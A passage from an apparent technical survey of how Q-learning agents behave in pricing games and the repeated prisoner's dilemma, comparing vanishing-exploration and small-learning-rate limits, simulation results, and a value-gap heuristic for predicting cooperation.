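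| One learner explores | The other explores | Median | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any price | Any price | 1,700 | 6.1 billion |
| Any price | Nothing | 2,100 | 140,000 |
| Any price | Only profitable prices | 700 | 93,000 |
| Any price | Only the best reply | 57 | 5,100 |

The first row excludes the 7 per cent of its settings that did not finish within the computing limit. All settings in the other rows finished. Stopping one learner from exploring does not shorten the median wait, but it removes the extremely long waits even though there is less exploration in total. This supports the proposed cause.

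It may also explain Lambin's result on market entry. When an established firm has stopped exploring but a new entrant explores, the two learners reach the Nash price. The established firm's inflated estimates decline, and nothing restores them.

Xu and Zhao apply the same reasoning to auctions. Banchio and Skrzypacz found that Q-learning bidders reach the Nash equilibrium when the winner pays the loser's bid, but bid too low when the winner pays its own bid. Under the theorem, both auctions have the same limit as exploration vanishes, but they approach it at different speeds because a bidder that pays its own bid loses more by trying a high one, and these unprofitable trials inflate its estimates for high bids.

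### Learning about prices that were not charged

So far, each learner has revised only its estimate for the price it charged, which is called asynchronous updating. Under synchronous updating, a learner also works out what its other prices would have earned and revises all of its estimates in every period. In the four-price example, learners who share the market at 10 would see that charging 8 would have earned 8 + 5 = 13. Their estimates for 8 would rise above 10 even if neither had ever tried it, so the high price could not last.

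Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, compared asynchronous and synchronous learning in a market with a production cost of 2 and a monopoly price of 10. The learners did not explore, gave no weight to future profits, and began with high estimates that led them to try many prices. In 100 runs, asynchronous learners settled at a median price of 8.34 and never below 5.06. Synchronous learners settled at a Nash price of 2.13 in every run, after about 105 periods.

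Asker and colleagues also let the asynchronous learners explore for 10,000 periods before stopping. The median price was 8.03 with little exploration and 4.15 with heavy exploration, where the learners were still choosing at random 40 per cent of the time at the end. These short runs are consistent with the theorem, but they show that heavy exploration over a limited time need not produce competitive prices.

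Learners may not need complete information about their market to keep prices low. When Asker and colleagues gave the learners only the information that a higher price never increases sales, the highest final price in 100 runs was 3.84. Increasing the number of asynchronous learners from two to five also lowered prices, to a median of 2.03, which is a Nash price.

Synchronous learners that give no weight to the future can provably settle only at a Nash equilibrium. Xu and Zhao extend this result to positive discount factors for memoryless learners in their class of games, and show that such learners always reach the Nash price, even without exploration. The guarantee does not carry over to learners with memory. When Asker and colleagues let synchronous learners observe the previous period's prices and set the discount factor to 0.95, the median price was 6.25, well above the highest Nash price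 of about 2.5. A synchronous learner can calculate what another price would have earned in the current period, but not how its rival would have reacted in the next.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that standard algorithms that learn only from their own payoffs often reach the Nash price when firms sell identical goods. These include Exp3 and UCB, which choose among actions with unknown payoffs, and PPO, which adjusts its behaviour directly to increase its total reward. The long delays that Xu and Zhao measure should therefore not be attributed to learning algorithms in general.

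### Is the difference only one of speed?

Xu and Zhao conclude that the gap between their theorem and the high prices in simulations is "entirely a matter of speed". Their simulations support this when exploration is very rare. At ε = 10⁻¹⁰, the learners reached the Nash price in most settings, and the settings that took too long were those where the random-walk model predicts extremely long waits.

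The claim needs qualifying for simulations in which exploration fades, because the learners lock in and running them longer does not help. In the theorem, learners reach the Nash state through exploratory moves far enough apart for them to settle in between. Under the schedule that Calvano and colleagues used, nearly all the random draws come early and close together. Their programs also had memory, so the theorem would not apply to them even if exploration continued.

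A further problem concerns learners that explore at a constant rate for ever. The theorem is about the share of time spent in the Nash state as ε goes to zero, whereas the simulations measure the time until the learners first reach it. To see how the two are related, suppose that the pair takes T/ε periods on average to reach the Nash state from high prices, and that it leaves the Nash state with probability cε² per period, since leaving takes two exploratory moves. By the two-state formula, the Nash state's stationary share is

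1 / (1 + cTε).

T therefore affects speed and, at a fixed exploration rate, also determines the share of an infinite run that the learners spend at the Nash price. If c is 1/1,000, for example, and T is 580,000, as in the table for a discount factor of 0.75, the share is nearly 100 per cent at ε = 10⁻¹⁰, 63 per cent at 0.001 and 15 per cent at 0.01. At ε = 0.01, the learners would charge more than the Nash price most of the time, however long they ran.

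These percentages are illustrative, because the simulations ended at the first arrival and give no estimate of c. The learners might also return to the Nash price faster than they first reached it, since their estimates would be less inflated than at the start. Running the sessions past the first arrival, at exploration rates firms might use, would measure the share directly.

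## The prisoner's dilemma without memory: vanishing exploration against a vanishing learning rate

In the prisoner's dilemma, two memoryless Q-learners that explore uniformly end up defecting as the exploration rate ε goes to zero. The proofs by Dolgopolov and by Xu and Zhao hold the learning rate α fixed. If ε is fixed and α goes to zero instead, the same learners can appear to cooperate nearly all the time.

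Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, study this alternative with an investment game. Each player has 2 dollars and either cooperates by investing them in a common pool or defects by keeping them. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players divide it equally.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2g, 2g | g, 2 + g |
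| **Defect** | 2 + g, g | 2, 2 |

A player always earns 2 − g more by defecting than by cooperating, so the incentive to defect shrinks as g approaches 2. With g = 1.6, each player earns 3.2 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3.6 and the cooperator earns 1.6.

### From random learning to a differential equation

When α is small, each payoff moves an estimate only slightly, and many random events average out before the estimates have changed much. One can then replace each random update by its average. Measure time in units of 1/α periods and set the discount factor δ to 0. While both learners prefer to cooperate, their estimates follow

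dQ(C)/dt = (1 − ε/2) · [2g − εg/2 − Q(C)]

dQ(D)/dt = (ε/2) · [2 + g − εg/2 − Q(D)].

The factors in front are the probabilities of playing each action, since a learner updates only the action it takes. The first terms in the brackets are the average payoffs against a partner who cooperates with probability 1 − ε/2. While both prefer to defect, the two factors change places and the payoffs change:

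dQ(C)/dt = (ε/2) · [g + εg/2 − Q(C)]

dQ(D)/dt = (1 − ε/2) · [2 + εg/2 − Q(D)].

Suppose that g = 1.6, ε is small, and both learners are cooperating, with each estimating the value of cooperating at about 3.2. When a learner occasionally tries defecting, it earns 3.6, so its estimate for defecting slowly rises. When that estimate passes 3.2, both learners switch to defecting. They now earn 2, and the estimate for defecting drops quickly because they defect almost every period. The estimate for cooperating barely moves because they seldom cooperate. The estimate for defecting soon falls below it, and both learners return to cooperating.

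Banchio and Mantegazza call this link between the learners' estimates spontaneous coupling. Cooperation recovers without either learner punishing the other, because each learner estimates the value of cooperating almost entirely from periods when its partner was cooperating too.

The equations also show why the theory predicts more cooperation when exploration is rarer. Close to the switching point, the estimate for defecting rises at a speed of (ε/2) · (3.6 − 3.2) = 0.2ε during cooperation and falls at about 3.2 − 2 = 1.2 during defection. For the rises and falls to balance, the time spent defecting must be about ε/6 of the time spent cooperating. Lower exploration slows the rise but not the fall, so the cooperative phases become longer relative to the defecting ones.

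As α goes to zero, the cycles shrink to a single point where the learners are indifferent between the two actions. Banchio and Mantegazza derive a formula for the share of time they spend cooperating there. It gives these values:

| ε | g = 1.2 | g = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | No cycle | 90% |
| 0.1 | 86% | 98% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 99.8% |
| 0.00001 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The cycle exists only if ε is below 1 − √((2 − g)/g), which is 0.18 for g = 1.2 and 0.5 for g = 1.6. If ε is higher, the equations always lead to mutual defection. Mutual defection remains a resting point even when the cycle exists, so the outcome then depends on the initial estimates, and the percentages apply only to pairs that start in the region leading to the cycle.

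Rare exploration is one way to make a learner update its estimates for different actions at very different speeds, and Banchio and Mantegazza show that this difference is the underlying cause. They prove that a learner that updates all its estimates at the same rate, like the synchronous learners in the previous section, learns to play a dominant action in the small-α limit, whatever learning algorithms its opponents use.

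### Two limits that describe different things

For a given g, sending ε to zero at a fixed α gives a cooperation share of 0 per cent. For pairs that start in the right region, sending α to zero first and ε afterwards gives a share of 100 per cent. This resembles the disagreements over the order of limits in large populations, but here the two calculations also measure different things.

The vanishing-exploration result concerns the stationary distribution, so it describes an infinite run. The convergence theorem that justifies the differential equation covers only a fixed stretch of rescaled time. It guarantees that the learners stay close to the equation's solution for, say, 100/α periods, if α is small enough. It does not rule out that they later move to mutual defection and stay there. The theorem also applies only while both learners keep the same preferred actions. To describe motion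 at the point where a preferred action changes, Banchio and Mantegazza take a weighted average of the equations on either side, a standard convention for equations that change abruptly.

They compared the formula with simulated learners at α = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, measuring behaviour over the last 20,000 of 100,000 periods. The learners defected when g was low and cooperated most of the time when g was high, and the measured shares were close to the formula. All the learners began with estimates higher than the value of any possible payoff stream. The experiment shows that cooperation can last for 100,000 periods from this optimistic start, but not that it would arise from mutual defection.

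### Testing the theory away from its baseline

Xu and Zhao repeated the comparison with other settings. They ran each pair for 500/(αε) periods, which is 100,000 at the original α and ε, as before. They recorded how often each learner preferred cooperation during the last fifth of the run. Runs are longer when either rate is lower, so that learners who explore rarely or learn slowly still have time to revise their estimates for the action they seldom play.

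| α | ε | δ | Periods | Cooperation in the last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 100,000 | The benchmark for the rows below |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 100,000 | Much lower than the benchmark for g up to 1.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.00001 | 0.99 | 1 billion | Lower for g up to 1.6, and appears only from about that value |
| 0.005 | 0.00001 | 0.99 | 10 billion | Appears only from a g of about 1.8 |

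None of these changes fits the differential equation. According to the formula, less exploration should increase cooperation and allow it at almost any g above 1. The discount factor should have no effect, because it rescales all the estimates equally. A lower learning rate should make the learners follow the theory more closely, but it made cooperation harder to sustain.

When Xu and Zhao set ε = 0.00001 and ran the learners until they converged, the results agreed with the vanishing-exploration limit. With α = 0.005, even pairs with g = 1.87 eventually reached mutual defection, although defecting alone raises a player's payoff only from 3.74 to 3.87. Convergence took much longer as g rose. When defection is barely profitable, trying it changes the estimates much as trying an unprofitable price does in the pricing games, so it does little to move the learners towards the equilibrium.

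This slow convergence makes the cooperation shares hard to interpret. At α = 0.005, learners with g above about 1.8 were still cooperating in the last fifth of 10 billion periods, but pairs with g = 1.87 eventually defected. A finite run alone cannot show whether cooperation is part of the stationary distribution or only persists while the learners slowly move towards defection. Starting more runs from mutual defection would help distinguish these cases. If those pairs never began to cooperate, the cooperation in the other runs would reflect their starting point.

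### Learners that fall out of step

Xu and Zhao attribute the failure of the differential equation to a symmetry that real learners do not have. If both learners start with the same estimates, averaged updates keep them identical forever. In a real run, the learners explore at different times, so their estimates drift apart.

For example, take g = 1.6, α = 0.05 and δ = 0, and suppose that both learners are cooperating, with estimates of 3.2 for cooperation and 3.19 for defection. If one of them tries defection, its estimate for defection rises to 3.21. Its partner receives a payoff of 1.6, which lowers the partner's estimate for cooperation to 3.12. Both now estimate defection above cooperation, so both start to defect in the next period.

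If the partner's estimate for defecting is 2.5, however, the partner receives 12 payoffs of 1.6 for cooperating before it switches. By then its estimate for cooperating has fallen from 3.2 to about 2.46. Learners that switch at different times can keep lowering each other's estimates in this way. If both estimates for cooperating fall below 2, the value of mutual defection, neither learner's estimates favor a return to cooperation.

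Once both learners' estimates are accurate, they can leave mutual defection only by trying cooperation in the same round. For cooperation to look better than defection, they need six of these joint trials at α = 0.05 and 58 at α = 0.005, with hardly any lone trials in between to undo their effect. At ε = 0.00001, the partner also cooperates in only about one in 200,000 of a learner's trials of cooperation.

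Banchio and Mantegazza also examined unequal starting estimates, which make the differential equation chaotic. Tiny differences in the starting point then grow until the paths have nothing in common. In one example, the distance between two paths grew by 20 orders of magnitude. In another, the learners still spent over 90 per cent of the time nearly indifferent between the two actions. They conclude that the cycles persist without symmetry. This answers the objection for the averaged equation, but an actual run also has random fluctuations that can carry the learners into mutual defection.

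Their formula requires equal exploration rates as well. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) uses simulations to study learners whose rates differ.

### Slow learning with more than one resting point

To find how a random process divides its time between the two resting points of a differential equation, one must calculate how often random events carry it from one to the other. The equation alone does not determine this division. Williams does the calculation for a different learning rule in *Stochastic Stability in Discounted Stochastic Fictitious Play*.

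Each of Williams's players holds a belief about how likely the opponent is to choose each action. In every period, random shocks alter the player's payoffs, and the player chooses the action that looks best given the belief and those shocks. After seeing the opponent's action, the player moves the belief a fixed fraction α of the way towards it. Williams keeps the size of the shocks fixed and lets α go to zero.

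Beliefs then follow a differential equation most of the time, but an unusual run of shocks can push them from one equilibrium to another. The average wait for such an escape grows like e^(V/α), where V is the smallest weight of any path out. A path has a larger weight when the choices it requires are less likely. To find the equilibrium with nearly all the long-run probability, Williams applies the tree method with these weights in place of resistances. In symmetric two-action games with two stable equilibria, this is the risk-dominant equilibrium.

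One of Williams's examples is a coordination game in which matching on the risk-dominant action gives a payoff of 3 and matching on the other gives 4. With a shock standard deviation of 1, the escape barrier is 0.279 for the higher-payoff equilibrium and 3.712 for the risk-dominant one. Williams simulated 1,000 pairs at a learning rate of α = 0.1, starting from the unstable point between the equilibria. After 100 periods they were almost evenly divided, and after 5,000 nearly all were at the risk-dominant equilibrium. Lowering α to 0.01 would concentrate the stationary distribution further, but by the formula for escape times, it would also lengthen the wait to leave the higher-payoff equilibrium by a factor of about 80 billion. Lowering the exploration rate involves the same tradeoff between concentration and speed.

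The two kinds of limit can also select different equilibria. In a three-action coordination game from Young, the equilibria pay 6, 7 and 8. Rare uniform mistakes select the one that pays 7, because the easiest way to leave the best equilibrium is through mistaken choices of the worst action. In Williams's model, players almost never choose that action, because only very large shocks would make it look attractive, so the limit selects the best equilibrium.

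These results do not apply directly to Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma. Williams's players observe each other's actions and revise their beliefs whatever they do, so they do not keep an outdated estimate for an action they have stopped playing. With small shocks, they would nearly always defect. But the method shows that predicting stationary shares from the theory of spontaneous coupling would require knowing how unlikely moves between the cooperative cycle and mutual defection are in each direction.

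A small learning rate has much simpler effects when there is only one resting point. In *Multi-Agent Learning Under Uncertainty*, Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) study players who choose from a continuous range of actions and adjust them at a constant learning rate, using noisy information about which direction improves their payoffs. In strongly monotone games, which have a single equilibrium that attracts play from everywhere, the players keep leaving the equilibrium and returning close to it.

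Lotidis and colleagues prove that, in the long run, play spends at most a fraction R²/r² of its time further than r from the equilibrium, where R is proportional to the square root of the learning rate. Play therefore spends at least 89 per cent of its time within 3R of the equilibrium, and quartering the learning rate halves that distance. The bound requires that the equilibrium is away from the edge of the available actions and that the noise can push play in every direction.

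For a fixed distance well above R, the bound on the average time to get that close grows only in proportion to one over the learning rate, whereas Williams's waiting times grow exponentially because his players must escape one equilibrium to reach another. But a single equilibrium does not guarantee concentration. Lotidis and colleagues show that in zero-sum games where nothing pulls the players back, noise makes them drift away from equilibrium on average.

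### Comparing the learning rate with the exploration rate

How much two Q-learners learn between exploratory moves determines which limit describes them better. The estimate for an action that a learner keeps playing takes about 1/(α(1 − δ)) periods to adjust. A learner draws a random action once every 1/ε periods on average. One can therefore compare α(1 − δ) with ε, or α with ε when the learners give little weight to the future.

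If α(1 − δ) is much smaller than ε, each learner explores many times while its estimates adjust, and the random trials average out. The differential equation then describes well how the learners move and where they come to rest. If there are several resting points, it does not give the stationary share of each.

If α(1 − δ) is much larger than ε, the learners usually settle before anyone explores again. Counting the exploratory moves between absorbing states then describes their behaviour better. For the stationary distribution to be close to the limit, ε must also be small enough that the constants the limit discards have little effect. When the two rates are similar, neither limit is reliable, and one has to simulate the learners at the rates they use.

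This comparison helps to explain Xu and Zhao's results. At their benchmark, a learner makes about 200 random draws in the time its estimates take to adjust. With δ = 0.01 it makes only two, so averaging works less well and cooperation falls. With ε = 0.00001 it makes 0.02 draws at α = 0.05, and still only 0.2 at α = 0.005. Lowering α to 0.005 therefore did not bring the learners into the range where the differential equation should apply, which would require an α well below 0.001. These results show that the equation fails when exploration is this rare, but they do not test the limit that Banchio and Mantegazza analysed.

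When exploration fades while α stays fixed, as in the pricing experiments of Calvano and colleagues, learners move from one range to the other during a single run. They start with many random draws for each adjustment of their estimates and end with almost none, so neither limit describes the whole run.

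## Learners with one period of memory under constant exploration

The proofs that uniform exploration selects defection apply to learners without memory. Meylahn and Schäfer study two Q-learners that remember the last round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and can therefore punish a defection. The learning rate α and the exploration rate ε stay constant. The learners never settle permanently on one strategy, so Meylahn and Schäfer measure the share of time they spend using cooperative strategies. That share is more than half for many payoffs and discount factors.

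### Sixteen strategies and three equilibria

Of the 16 strategies open to each learner, five account for most of what the learners do.

| Strategy | After both defected | After only one cooperated | After both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Grim trigger | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
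| Anti-grim trigger | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |

As before, T is the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, R from mutual cooperation, P from mutual defection and S from cooperating against a defector. For all payoffs of this kind, it is an equilibrium for both learners to always defect. Grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift are equilibria only if the learners care enough about the future. When exploration is very rare, grim trigger requires a discount factor δ above (T − R)/(T − P), and win-stay, lose-shift requires one above (T − R)/(R − P). With T = 1, R = 0.8, P = 0.2 and S = 0, these thresholds are 0.25 and 0.33.

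Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last action, is not an equilibrium. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* explains why for one version of the game, where a learner facing tit-for-tat does best by always cooperating if it is patient and always defecting if it is not.

Grim trigger sustains cooperation only while nobody explores. If both players use it, one exploratory defection makes both defect, and they return to cooperation only when exploration makes both cooperate in the same period. With ε = 0.1, a player departs from its strategy with probability 0.05, so the pair leaves mutual cooperation with probability 0.0975 per period and returns with probability 0.0025. By the two-state formula, both cooperate in 2.5 per cent of periods.

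After a lone defection, two players using win-stay, lose-shift both defect once and then both cooperate again. At ε = 0.1, both cooperate in 82 per cent of periods, both defect in 9 per cent, and only one cooperates in the rest. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore treat win-stay, lose-shift as the only one of the three equilibria that leads to stable cooperation.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

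They prove that, if α is small enough, the learners keep returning to every pair in which each strategy is a best response to some strategy, not necessarily the partner's.

The proof relies on exploration. Each player takes any given action with probability at least ε/2, so any sequence of K rounds has probability at least (ε/2)^(2K), which is tiny but positive. For K rounds, the two players may therefore behave exactly as if each were following some fixed strategy. Each then learns as it would against an opponent that used that strategy. An existing error bound for Q-learning at a constant learning rate shows that, if K is large and α is small, both probably end up preferring the best response to what they saw. Since this can happen from any starting point, it happens infinitely often.

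The proof needs a very small learning rate. With the payoffs above, δ = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, the formula for the critical rate gives at most about 4 × 10⁻⁸, while the main simulations use rates between 0.1 and 0.2. The theorem may hold at those rates too, but this proof does not show that it does.

A process can return to a pair infinitely often without the share of time it spends there converging. For example, if a process alternates between two states and each visit lasts ten times as long as the last, it returns to both forever, but the share of time it spends in each keeps oscillating. Meylahn and Schäfer conjecture that for these learners the shares converge to values that do not depend on the initial estimates.

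They outline a possible proof that requires four conditions and verify three of them. They leave open whether the fourth, a smoothness condition called the strong Feller property, holds. It probably fails for the current model, because it requires the randomness in each period to spread the estimates over a continuous range, and each period has only four possible outcomes. They suggest that random noise in the payoffs would probably remove this kind of difficulty and note that the conjecture could still be true without the condition.

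### The smallest value gap

Meylahn and Schäfer use a heuristic to predict which equilibrium the learners spend more time in. At an equilibrium with accurate estimates, each learner has a value gap for every possible outcome of the last round. The gap is its estimate for the action it prefers after that outcome minus its estimate for the other action. The learners leave the equilibrium only if random events reverse at least one of these gaps. The smallest gap is the easiest to reverse, so the equilibrium whose smallest gap is larger should last longer.

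The gaps are easy to find when exploration is very rare. If both players always defect, a player that cooperates once earns S instead of P and doesn't affect later play, so the gap is P − S, or 0.2 with the payoffs above.

Now suppose both use win-stay, lose-shift and have just cooperated. A player that cooperates again earns R now and R in the next period. If it defects, it earns T now and P in the next period, after which both return to cooperation. The gap is

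R − T + δ(R − P),

which is −0.2 + 0.6δ in the example. The gap after mutual defection is the same. The gap after only one player cooperated is larger by T − R + P − S, so it does not matter for the comparison.

Exploration changes these gaps because a player can no longer be sure what its partner will do. The partner follows its strategy with probability 1 − ε/2, which gives

always defect: (1 − ε/2)(P − S) + (ε/2)(T − R)

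win-stay, lose-shift: (1 − ε/2)(R − T) − (ε/2)(P − S) + δ(1 − ε)[(1 − ε/2)(R − P) − (ε/2)(T − S)].

The part multiplied by δ is the future reward for cooperating now. It shrinks as ε rises, because cooperating becomes a less reliable way to bring about cooperation in the next period. Setting the two gaps equal and solving for δ gives Meylahn and Schäfer's critical discount factor:

δᶜ = 2(T + P − R − S) / ((1 − ε)[2(R − P) + ε(P + S − R − T)]).

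The heuristic predicts that cooperation dominates if δ is above δᶜ and defection dominates if it is below. The following figures are calculated from these formulas, not from simulations, using T = 1, R = 0.8, P = 0.2 and S = 0.

| ε | Critical discount factor | Gap at δ = 0.8, win-stay, lose-shift | Gap at δ = 0.8, always defect | Prediction at δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.20 | Cooperation |
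| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.20 | Cooperation |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.20 | Defection |
| 0.2 | 1.14 | 0.08 | 0.20 | Defection |

At δ = 0.8, the predicted outcome changes from cooperation to defection when ε reaches about 0.075. Above about 0.16, no discount factor below 1 is high enough for cooperation to dominate. Win-stay, lose-shift is still an equilibrium at ε = 0.2, but by this reasoning the learners leave it more easily than mutual defection.

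An analyst who took ε to zero in this formula would therefore predict cooperation for learners that explore 10 per cent of the time, but the formula predicts defection at that exploration rate. The opposite error is possible in the pricing games without memory, since the limit predicts competition and the simulated programs often charge high prices.

### What the gap leaves out

How long an equilibrium lasts depends on the size of the random fluctuations and the gap they must overcome. Meylahn and Schäfer ignore the fluctuations because the exploration rate, which causes them, is the same at every equilibrium. They acknowledge that the estimates can still fluctuate by different amounts from one equilibrium to another.

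In the example with δ = 0.8, very rare exploration and a learning rate of 0.1, a single exploratory move disturbs the cooperative equilibrium but not the defecting one. Comparing the gaps does not account for this. If one of two players using win-stay, lose-shift defects after mutual cooperation, its partner earns 0 instead of 0.8 and then goes through a round of mutual defection. The partner's estimate for cooperating falls by 0.128, nearly half of the 0.28 gap. If one of two players who always defect tries cooperating, it earns 0, as it expected, and its partner earns more than usual by defecting, so neither player's gap shrinks.

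*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* derives escape rates that include both factors, in a simpler setting. A single Q-learner plays a one-shot coordination game against a copy of itself and updates its estimates from the average of B periods at a time. The payoffs satisfy R > T > P > S, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. When exploration is rare but each batch still contains many exploratory moves, the rates of leaving them are roughly

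leaving cooperation: exp[−B(R − T)² / (α(T − P)²)]

leaving defection: exp[−B(P − S)² / (α(R − S)²)].

The numerators contain the squared value gaps. The denominators contain the spread of payoffs that a learner gets when it tries the other action.

The coordination game from the first section fits these conditions, with A as cooperation and B as defection. By these formulas, the learner leaves B far more often than A and spends most of its time at A, even though B is the risk-dominant equilibrium and has the larger gap (2 at mutual B, 1 at mutual A). This is because payoffs fluctuate more at B. A learner that tries the other action earns either 3 or 2 at mutual A, and either 0 or 4 at mutual B, so the ratio of squared gap to squared spread is 1 at mutual A and only ¼ at mutual B.

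Comparing gaps can thus pick the wrong equilibrium in at least one kind of game. Simulations are needed to determine whether it does so in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

The gaps do help explain why grim trigger is nearly absent from Meylahn and Schäfer's runs. When both players use it and are defecting, cooperation restarts if both happen to try cooperating in the same round. This small chance makes cooperating slightly more attractive, so the gap is always smaller than under always defect. In the example with δ = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, it is 0.11 instead of 0.20, and it disappears if δ exceeds 0.93.

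Meylahn and Schäfer do not compute which strategies are stochastically stable, so their results do not directly refute a vanishing-exploration prediction. Computing them would require counting the exploratory moves between resting states, including states that differ only in the learners' estimates. The heuristic's value at ε close to zero cannot replace this calculation.

### Ten starting points

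To test whether 200 million periods were long enough, Meylahn and Schäfer started the ten runs of each setting from different estimates:

- every estimate at the highest possible value;
- every estimate at the lowest possible value;
- the accurate estimates for each of the three equilibria;
- five sets drawn at random.

A setting counted as stationary if the occupation times of the five main strategy pairs agreed to within 0.05 across the runs. In each of these pairs, both players use the same strategy from the table above.

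Starting runs at the equilibria is a stricter test than starting them at random. If learners needed a billion periods to leave mutual defection, ten random starts might all miss it or all fall into it, and the runs would agree even though the outcome depended on where they started. Starting one run at mutual defection and another at win-stay, lose-shift would reveal that dependence.

The test also requires many moves between equilibria. Suppose a pair divides its time equally between two equilibria. By a rough calculation, ten runs of this length will usually agree to within 0.05 only if the average stay in each equilibrium is no longer than about 200,000 periods. With longer stays, chance alone makes the occupation times differ too much.

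Meylahn and Schäfer applied the test for learning rates (α) and exploration rates from 0.01 to 0.20 and discount factors (δ) from 0.65 to 0.85. When both rates were low, the runs never mixed within the 200 million periods. The exploration rate needed to pass was roughly proportional to δ/α, so halving the learning rate about doubled it. At δ = 0.85 the boundary between passing and failing was unclear, and in many settings the runs came close to one another but still switched between long phases of different behaviour.

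They therefore used learning and exploration rates of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2 for their main simulations. This makes the stationary shares credible but leaves out the low exploration rates where the vanishing-exploration limit is most likely to be accurate. The flip at ε = 0.075 in the example is also below this range, but the heuristic predicts a similar flip within it, from cooperation at ε = 0.15 to defection at ε = 0.2, when R = 0.9 and δ = 0.65.

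### How well the heuristic predicts

The main simulations covered 13,680 parameter settings, all with T = 1 and S = 0, and ran each setting ten times. Meylahn and Schäfer called a setting cooperative if always cooperate, win-stay-lose-shift and anti-grim trigger together took up more than half of the time spent in the five main pairs. They then checked how often the critical discount factor correctly predicted whether a setting was cooperative.

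They scored the predictions with macro F1, which ranges from 0 to 1. For each of the two outcomes, it combines the share of predictions of that outcome that were right with the share of actual cases that the rule found, then averages the two results. A rule that always makes the same prediction scores at most 0.5. The heuristic scored between 0.91 and 0.92 for every combination of learning and exploration rates.

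The grid contains many easy cases, such as settings where mutual cooperation has a barely higher payoff than mutual defection, and these raise the score. A harder test is to move the boundary. The score fell when Meylahn and Schäfer shifted it in either direction along R, P or δ, so the formula puts the boundary close to the best position. The simulated boundary also moves in the predicted direction as ε changes. However, the simulated boundary is curved while the heuristic's is straight, and the two diverge as δ rises.

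The score depends heavily on how cooperation is defined. Two players using anti-grim trigger alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they cooperate only half the time, yet their strategy counts as cooperative. The five main pairs also cover on average only 90 per cent of the run when both rates are 0.1, and 77 per cent when both are 0.2. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore repeated the test using the players' actions instead of their strategies.

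| A setting counts as cooperative if | Macro F1 score |
|---|---|
| both players defect less than half the time | about 0.95 |
| both players cooperate at least half the time | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| both players cooperate more than half as often as under win-stay, lose-shift | 0.7 to 0.9 |

The score for mutual cooperation is low partly because exploration limits how often even win-stay, lose-shift can produce it. At ε = 0.2, two players who always use that strategy both cooperate in only 67 per cent of periods. If no other strategy produced mutual cooperation, they would have to use win-stay, lose-shift 75 per cent of the time for both to cooperate in half of all periods. Near the predicted boundary, the learners also spend much of their time in rounds where only one of them cooperates, and each player is the one cooperating equally often.

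The heuristic is therefore good at predicting when learners no longer defect most of the time, but much weaker at predicting when they mostly cooperate. A regulator might care about either. A round in which only one player cooperates is like a period when one shop undercuts the other and customers could buy at the lower price.

Meylahn and Schäfer also scored the heuristic at two settings that failed the stationarity test. It scored 0.85 when both rates were 0.05, and 0.82 when both were 0.025. The fall could mean that the heuristic gets worse as exploration becomes rarer, or that the runs were too short to show the stationary shares. Longer runs could distinguish the two explanations.

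### Cooperation at the end of a run

Most earlier work on learners with memory measured where they end up. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) prove in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that learners can move from mutual defection to win-stay, lose-shift. They study self-play, in which both players act on a single shared table of estimates, and start the learners with optimistic estimates for cooperating.

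The learners at first defect after every outcome, and their estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls towards its true value. When it drops below the optimistic estimate for cooperating, both players start cooperating after mutual defection. They switch together because they share a table of estimates. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, as under anti-grim trigger. Meanwhile, the estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation also falls. Once it is below the estimate for cooperating, they play win-stay, lose-shift.

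The proof covers positive exploration rates if the learning rate is small enough. It shows that learners can move from defection to cooperation, but not how long they keep cooperating if they continue to explore. The proof also depends on the shared table, because a learner that switched alone would meet a partner who still defects.

Schaefer (2022), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated separate learners at constant exploration rates between 0.01 and 0.1. For each of 150,000 parameter combinations, Schaefer ran 100 games of a million periods and recorded the final strategies. Schaefer predicted where cooperative strategies would appear by applying Foster and Young's model of evolution under continual shocks to a choice between grim trigger and always defecting. Cooperation required stricter conditions than stochastic stability implies, and the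 incentives it required rose with the exploration rate.

The prediction comes from a different process, with two strategies and no Q-values, so this comparison does not test the stochastic stability of the Q-learners themselves. The games also lasted only a million periods. Learners with low initial estimates cooperated less often, which suggests that this was not always long enough for the starting point to stop mattering. Meylahn and Schäfer found that the starting point still mattered after 200 million periods at some of the same rates.

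### Fluctuations that favour cooperation

In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) separated the effect of random fluctuations from the effect of the average learning dynamics. Their learners use Expected SARSA, which resembles Q-learning but values the next state by averaging over the actions the learner might take there, including exploratory ones.

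They first removed the randomness by giving each learner exact average payoffs against its partner's current strategy. With a learning rate of 1, at most 1.6 per cent of starting strategy pairs led to win-stay, lose-shift. With learning and exploration rates below about 0.1, between 40 and 50 per cent of random starting estimates did. The rest led to one of the other two equilibria, and without fluctuations the learners stayed there.

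Barfuss and Meylahn then let the learners estimate the averages from batches of a few thousand periods, which brings back some of the randomness. The share of runs at win-stay, lose-shift rose to more than 80 per cent, while the shares at always defect and grim trigger rose at first and then declined. Learners were evidently leaving these two equilibria more often than they left win-stay, lose-shift, which is the pattern the value-gap heuristic is meant to predict.

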